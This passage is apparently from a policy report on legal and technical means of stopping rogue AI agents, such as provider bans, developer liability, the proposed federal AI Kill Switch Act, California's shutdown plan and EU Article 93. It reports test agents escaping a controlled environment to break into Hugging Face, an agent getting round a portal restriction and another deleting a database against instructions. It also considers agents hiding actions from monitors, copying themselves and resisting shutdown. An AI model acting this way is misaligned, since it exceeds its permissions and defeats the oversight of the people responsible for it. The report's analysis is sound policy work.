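Microsoft said on 1 July that it had fixed the problem, but No-IP denied this. The next day, after No-IP's lawyers contacted it, Microsoft agreed to have the domains returned without waiting for a court order. No-IP got 22 domains back that day and the last on 3 July. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that the last users took nearly a week to get back online. In a settlement announced on 9 July, Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals, and the companies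 agreed to disable the malicious hostnames permanently.

Microsoft had found malicious software that No-IP's own checks had missed, so its complaint had a factual basis. But No-IP could have removed the hostnames itself. Its marketing manager said the company first heard from Microsoft through a knock at its chief executive's door at 7 am on the day of the takeover. Microsoft had told the judge that No-IP ignored abuse, but Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, called No-IP very responsive.

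The digital-rights group EFF accepted that Microsoft may have had to keep the case secret from the criminals, who could have moved elsewhere, but saw no reason to hide it from No-IP. Because nobody was there to contradict Microsoft, the judge never heard how many innocent users No-IP had. EFF also questioned whether an emergency order could bind the domain registries, which manage internet addresses, because they were neither parties to the case nor working with the defendants.

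If a judge ordered all requests for a model to pass through a police filter to catch one rogue agent, every customer would lose the model if the filter were too slow, and the police would have access to everyone's prompts if it worked. The judge should instead order the provider to block particular accounts, since the provider already checks requests at full volume. Where an agent works through another company's product, investigators should call that company first, unless they have evidence that the company is involved.

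### The provider as police and judge

Microsoft took 11 days from applying to a court to gaining control of No-IP's domains, whereas the agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. A provider can cancel an account's key in minutes once it has found the right account, so unless a government uses its own powers, only the provider can act while an attack is under way.

But the provider has to notice the attack. OpenAI had the records and the power to stop its agents but used neither in time. Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion on its systems a week before OpenAI knew who was responsible. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule should speed up its response but wouldn't help an outside victim whose report went to the wrong inbox.

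The objection to relying on providers is that a private company investigates, judges and punishes its own customers. It may act on evidence they can't see, and it also decides any appeal. Its commercial interests may affect its judgment, for example when the account belongs to a rival. Microsoft went to court over No-IP, but the judge heard only Microsoft's side and then left the company to enforce the order.

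The conflict of interest is worse when the rogue agent belongs to the provider. OpenAI chose the outside investigators for the Hugging Face attack and asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the activity in May. Forlini reports that OpenAI's account also omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents. OpenAI sensibly deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access to it, but a model involved in an attack is evidence, and a court or regulator should be able to make a company keep it.

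Courts can't take over routine account bans, which at Anthropic came to about 63,000 a day in the first half of 2026. Most bans affect one account, and a mistaken ban is less serious than a criminal conviction. Independent review would be more practical for decisions that affect many bystanders, such as cutting off a company whose software serves a million people. The provider could act immediately and then have to justify the decision to a judge or regulator within, for example, three days. The same body could review any case in which a company's own agent attacked an outsider.

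### Making someone answerable

California has tried to hold a developer responsible without proving that it meant to hack anyone. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

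One claim uses the state's law against unfair competition, which covers misleading statements about safety. The other calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents.

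The claim that the attack was foreseeable looks strong, since OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June. The public-nuisance claim is harder to assess because the known victims were particular companies and agencies, while California relies partly on the harm that unsafe testing might do to the wider public. The state argues that this potential harm outweighs the value of the testing. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

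California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, or about ten minutes of OpenAI's estimated revenue. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million people who had read a misleading safety statement, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. A court order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

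One advantage of holding developers liable is that every agent's model has a developer, even if nobody can find the operator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed the "liability exemption" he said AI companies were asking for. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, told Live Science that a company can't avoid responsibility just by saying that the AI acted on its own. Developer liability is less useful when the developer published the model's weights and someone else removed its safeguards, because the developer could no longer control what happened.

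Registration would make it easier to find operators. Anyone who ran an agent for long periods without supervision, or gave it access to other people's systems, would have to register a legally responsible person or company. Police could then start from the register, as they can from a car's number plate. The rule would need a threshold, because covering every agent would burden millions of people who use one to book a table or sort their email. Registration would also have failed in Microsoft's case, because the thieves used other people's keys and the register would have pointed to the victims.

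An agent identifier could work like a number plate. The agent would attach a code to its requests to websites and other outside services, and a victim could give the code to the provider, which would look up the operator. If the codes were widely used and hard to forge, Hugging Face might have learned on 13 July what OpenAI discovered on 20 July. But an agent that escapes may no longer carry its identifier. The Hugging Face agents reached the internet by a route that OpenAI hadn't approved, so a code added on the approved route wouldn't have appeared on their traffic.

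Websites could refuse visitors without an identifying code, but rogue agents could then pretend to be people. Stopping them would require people to identify themselves too. Microsoft made a similar demand in the No-IP case, arguing that No-IP should have collected every user's real name, address and telephone number and put them in a public database. EFF objected that the US Constitution protects anonymous speech. Identifying codes are therefore better suited to sensitive systems, such as banks and government databases, than to the whole internet.

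A duty to trace attacks would work without identifiers. A victim would send a sample of the attack to a central body, and every large developer and provider would have to search its records, including those of internal tests, within a day. The body would have to check that the victim was genuine, or anyone could use the procedure to find out what a competitor was asking its models. It would also need rules about what the police may see after a match.

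Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars have proposed "law-following AI", which would place a duty to obey important laws on the agent itself. Developers would have to build agents that refuse to break these laws, even when a user orders them to. An agent could owe this duty even if it had no rights and could not be punished. If it broke into a computer, a court could establish the breach from the agent's actions and hold its developer or operator responsible, without proof of what any person intended.

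Such a duty would have required the Medicare agent to stop when the portal denied it certain information, but the agent found a way round the restriction. The law is harder to apply in other cases, because an act that is legal for a security tester with permission can be a crime without it. The Hugging Face agents were allowed to attack targets inside their test, so they would have had to recognise where the permission ended. Laws also differ between countries, and an agent that obeyed all of them might refuse to help a dissident.

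Developers couldn't guarantee an agent's obedience either, but a regulator could measure it before release by giving the agent tasks that it could complete only by breaking in somewhere. According to Live Science, agents in AISI's tests took unsanctioned action in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, partly because some tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as intended. An agent that did so a thousand times less often would still overstep about 80 times in a million such runs.

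## Government powers to order a shutdown

Governments have mostly had to rely on laws written for other purposes to stop a frontier model in an emergency. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export controls. Members of Congress and the governor of California have since proposed powers designed for AI, and the European Commission has had such a power since August.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

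The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, sell access to it and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. A cloud company that resells another firm's model could also qualify, because the definition includes running a system that incorporates covered technology.

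The revenue test, read literally, could leave out new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so that model earned nothing in 2025. The department could argue that income from older models brings the company and its new models under the law. It could also settle the question in the rules it would have to write within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also need to be able to suspend a single account, user or "use pattern". The bill doesn't define a use pattern, but the term could cover hundreds of slight variations of one prompt sent from many accounts. When it writes the rules, the department must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the service, disabling a capability or moving customers who depend on the model to an earlier version,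 but it doesn't have to adopt them. These measures resemble the levels that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds, all of them outside red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) and other structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
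- conduct by the system that its developer or operator didn't intend, and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the second kind requires any harm. An agent that hid one trivial action from a monitor would meet the definition, but a model clearly about to cause a disaster might not, because nothing has happened yet. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, described it as letting the government act "when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But in the bill's text, credible risk appears only among the factors the department must consider when it writes the rules on milder measures.

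An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and the Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system ran), tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department must check this by audit, inspection or similar means.

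The duty to notify users applies as far as is practicable and has no exception for suspects. If the department ordered a provider to suspend a criminal's account, the provider would apparently have to tell the criminal why. A provider also can't notify people it doesn't know, such as a landlord whose contract software runs on its model, so it would have to rely on its customers to pass on the notice.

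A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. If the company asked the Secretary at the last moment and the Secretary took all five days, a full shutdown would last a week before the company had an answer. At the illustrative cost of $5 million an hour used earlier, customers would lose $840 million. The bill gives customers no right of appeal and sets no expiry date for an order.

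Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. These fines may be too small to deter the largest companies, since OpenAI's estimated revenue of $55 million a day is almost three times the higher fine. The department can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and few executives would defy a court order. Another clause excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A company whose switch failed in an emergency could try to invoke this clause, although Congress presumably didn't intend that.

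Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise it lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. He would be well placed to do so, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-ranking post. President Trump is a bigger obstacle, since he could veto the bill. He has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

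A competing bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could stop a dangerous training run, but Lieu's bill is better suited to a model that customers are already using.

### A criminal, a stolen key and a disobedient agent

The table applies the bill's wording to three kinds of rogue traffic.

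| Case | Would it allow an emergency order? | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses their own account | Probably not, unless the harm reaches 10 deaths or $100 million | Whether the criminal counts as the "operator" |
| A thief uses a stolen key | Probably not, with the same exception | Whether the key's owner counts as the "operator" |
| An agent acts against its operator's wishes | Yes, if it pursues a goal of its own | Whether forbidden steps towards an intended goal count |

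Suppose an extortion gang uses its own account to break into hospitals' computers. The bill requires the provider to be able to suspend accounts that breach the law or its terms, but doesn't require it to suspend them. The Secretary can force a suspension only if there is a covered incident. Even if the damage passed $100 million, the parties could argue over whether the model's conduct was "unintended by a developer or operator", because the gang intended it and the provider didn't.

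The bill never defines "operator", but its notice clause refers to operators and users separately, and the bill describes the provider as a company that "operates" the technology. If the gang is only a user, the provider is both developer and operator, and the model has pursued a goal the provider did not intend. That would be a loss-of-control scenario, which requires no minimum harm, so the Secretary could treat any successful jailbreak as an emergency. The sponsors can't have meant this, because the thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million would then have almost no purpose. Congress could fix this by defining an operator as whoever gives the system its instructions.

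That definition would also cover the stolen key. Without the definition, a court might treat the key's owner as the operator, for example a shop that uses the model to write product descriptions. A model that attacked other companies on a thief's instructions would then be pursuing a goal its operator didn't intend, even though it had obeyed every prompt. In either case, a proportionate order would be to cancel the key, but the provider can do that in minutes without an order. The power to block a use pattern is more helpful, since the provider could stop the thief's traffic and let the shop's requests continue until the shop had a new key.

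The bill is best suited to an agent that disobeys. If a company tells an agent to tidy its files and the agent starts renting servers to run copies of itself, that is a covered incident because the agent is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Resisting an instruction to shut down would be a second covered incident. The Secretary could act before the agent had done any damage.

More often, an agent pursues the right goal by forbidden means. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working on a task its operator had set, but it disobeyed its instructions. The bill gives disobedience as an example of loss of control only in "a context relating to critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context". A car-rental firm's bookings might not qualify as such a context, and the damage was presumably far below $100 million.

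The bill doesn't clearly cover either incident its sponsors cite. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as an answer to the attack on Hugging Face and to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the Hugging Face agents were taking part in a test, and the bill excludes structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast notes. The department could argue that a test ends when the agents leave the controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "structured testing". The printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, which may explain the mismatch. Amazon's researchers also found the Fable 5 jailbreak in a test, and the government has published no evidence that anyone used it to cause harm.

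### California's proposal

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In September 2026, having changed his position after AI attacks that summer, he asked state agencies for recommendations, including how to require such a switch. The agencies consulted four outside experts and published an 85-page report in November.

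Under the report's proposal, California officials could order a halt to a model if they had compelling evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were in serious danger of losing control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order. CalMatters reports that the power would apply when a company refused to act itself.

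This is better drafted than the federal bill. Officials could act before the harm happened, and the order would have to end. If cancelling 500 accounts was enough, they couldn't withdraw the whole model. The test depends on how serious the danger is, so it doesn't matter whether a criminal or the model intended it. A terrorist's use of a model to design a pathogen would probably meet the test, but it might not be a covered incident under the federal bill, since the model would be following its user's instructions.

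The proposed threshold is high. California law currently defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single event. A day's shutdown that costs customers $120 million and would certainly prevent a $1 billion disaster is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 12%. "Compelling evidence" presumably means a much higher chance than that. The state would therefore sometimes not order a shutdown that was worth its cost, which may be a reasonable trade-off for fewer needless orders.

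California would also learn of problems sooner, because companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the 15 days that both current state law and the federal bill allow. If OpenAI's agent had broken into an American equivalent of the Medicare portal and OpenAI had recorded the intrusion on 12 August, the company's report would have been due on 14 August instead of 27 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days that OpenAI took to find the intrusion.

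The proposal has no legal force yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". An ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Lawmakers could bring it into force immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses, or pass it by a simple majority in a special session and have it take effect about three months after the session ended.

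Wiblin expects companies to challenge such a law on free-speech and due-process grounds, and to argue that California is regulating beyond its borders. The last argument has some merit, because ordering a San Francisco company to halt a model would probably also cut off customers in Texas and France. A developer could apply a partial order only to Californian users, but that would do little about a rogue agent, which can send its requests from anywhere.

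Congress might also override the state. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict access to a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). The power has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), but the delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

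The Commission can fine a company that refuses its request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could therefore owe $600 million. The highest fine in the American bill would take 30 days to reach that amount.

Before requesting measures to reduce a risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a serious, substantiated concern about a risk to the EU as a whole. The article doesn't set this condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect the Commission to justify a withdrawal at least as well, because it is the more drastic step.

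The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code, according to its *Article 92*. The Commission's AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. This procedure would have been useful in June, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed over whether Fable 5 could do anything that other models couldn't, but it would be too slow for an attack in progress.

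The power applies to models rather than individual accounts, so it would do little against a single criminal or a stolen key. It could deal with a model whose safeguards had failed or whose agents repeatedly acted against their operators' instructions. Even then, withdrawing the model from the EU market would leave it running elsewhere, and people in Europe might reach it through a VPN.

The Commission first used its new powers on 29 August by sending model providers formal requests for information. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Digital SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology firms, had complained that Europe was silent about the Hugging Face attack. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests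 Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI says regulators should focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

### The case for a government switch

Lieu mainly argues that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, and that no law requires the companies behind the strongest models to be able to stop them. Moran presents the bill as "stewardship", a way to keep people in control while the technology advances. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that customers will trust companies that can stop their agents. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. This requirement is the less controversial half of the bill, and voters who support it don't necessarily support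 giving a cabinet secretary the power to order a shutdown.

The duty on companies is easy to defend because every provider needs a working way to stop its service, whoever gives the order. The June withdrawal showed that a shutdown involves many sessions, regions and cloud partners. California's version is stronger because an independent evaluator would check the company's plan. The company would also have to test how its shutdown might fail, for example because the model resisted or had copied its weights elsewhere.

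The argument for letting the government order a shutdown is that a company may be too slow or unwilling to act. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, points out that someone who spots a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them. In June, users lost access about nine hours after the US government first phoned Anthropic. ControlAI also wants governments to be able to stop several companies at once, which no single provider can do.

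OpenAI's failure to stop its agents after the June alert is good evidence that companies can be too slow. But a government can't order a shutdown over something it doesn't know about, and in July the victim didn't know whose model was responsible. Quick reporting would have mattered more than a new shutdown power. A government order is most useful when the authorities know which model is dangerous and the provider, which may bear little of the harm, refuses to act.

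Lieu's office also says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law in June. A purpose-built law could have required a proportionate order, notice to customers and a quick appeal. But the bill wouldn't repeal or limit the export powers. A future administration could use them to avoid the new procedure, unless Congress made the new law the only way to shut down a model within the United States.

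### Objections

Some critics fear that criminals or hostile states would take over the shutdown switch. A 2024 proposal would have put licences on AI chips that a regulator renewed remotely, and chips without a valid licence would have slowed down or stopped working. The proposal warned that criminals might target this mechanism, according to Slashdot. H.R. 9917 is safer in this respect because the department would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out. An attacker would have to forge an order or break into the company's controls, which exist anyway. The bill should specify how a company can verify an order quickly. California's proposal would make companies test whether outsiders could reach their shutdown controls.

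The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects that the bill draws on science-fiction stories, such as one in which a rogue AI locks out its controllers by changing the passwords on its own servers, and argues that "good science fiction makes for bad policy." But the Hugging Face attack was real. A lockout remains hypothetical, and the bill can address it by requiring a switch that doesn't depend on the servers the agent controls, such as one that cuts the power or uses the cloud company's own controls.

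False alarms are a more immediate danger. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage and a failure that closed American airspace came within days of disruption at JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and several government agencies. Many people suspected an attack, but officials blamed separate technical faults, and the Transportation Secretary traced the airspace closure to two newly installed routers. Markwayne Mullin, who helped lead the response, said he was 98% confident that foreign hackers weren't responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

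If officials had had a shutdown switch, they would have been under pressure to use it that week. Under the earlier assumptions, a six-hour precautionary shutdown costs customers $90 million ($30 million in lost service and $60 million in one-off losses), so it is worthwhile if the chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster is above 0.9%. Most attacks wouldn't depend on one provider's model. If one in ten did, a 2% chance of an attack would mean only a 0.2% chance that a shutdown would help. Shutting down a model might also have made matters worse, because the Director of National Intelligence attributed the outages partly to a rush of upgrades after AI tools had found flaws that needed repair.

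H.R. 9917 offers some protection against this mistake, since the Secretary must determine that a covered incident has already occurred. But the bill doesn't expressly require the Secretary to consider hospitals or power companies before giving an order. The department has to consider the risk to critical infrastructure only when it writes the general rules. Congress could move that requirement into the emergency clause and let vetted essential services stay connected unless they were involved in the incident.

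An order could also be political. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026 under a procurement law that the government had used against foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. Under H.R. 9917, the officials the Secretary must consult also serve the president, the required report to Congress has no deadline, and freedom-of-information laws wouldn't apply to non-public information that companies submit.

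The main safeguard is the appeals court, but a company could lose its customers before it won its appeal. A better rule would end every order after 72 hours unless a judge renewed it. The government would then need to produce evidence while the danger was still recent, and an official who wanted to punish a company could shut down its service for only three days without a judge's approval. A renewal hearing would be a small burden on a government that has good evidence.

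The US government cannot recall an open-weight model from other people's computers, and a Chinese provider might ignore its order. Most of the attackers using Artex who appeared in the FBI's evidence had already chosen Chinese models. TechRound calls a legal kill switch without the technical means to enforce it "a declaration rather than a control". These limits are a good reason not to use the power against ordinary cybercrime, but a weaker reason not to have it. The strongest models are closed, and open ones take several months to catch up, so an order could work during those months. It is therefore important to settle whether the bill's revenue test excludes newly released models.

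The hardest objection is that nobody has agreed on when an order is justified. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when. The federal bill settles the first two questions fairly well. For the third, it relies on a list of incidents that could include one concealed action by an agent but exclude a terrorist's use of a model to prepare an attack. California's standard is closer to the right one, though terms such as "compelling" and "imminent" leave officials a lot of discretion.

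Neither proposal expressly requires officials to estimate how much a shutdown would harm legitimate users or how much of the misuse would move to other models. An order should state both estimates, however rough, and explain why narrower measures would fail. Such a rule would have required the Commerce Department to address Anthropic's June claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.
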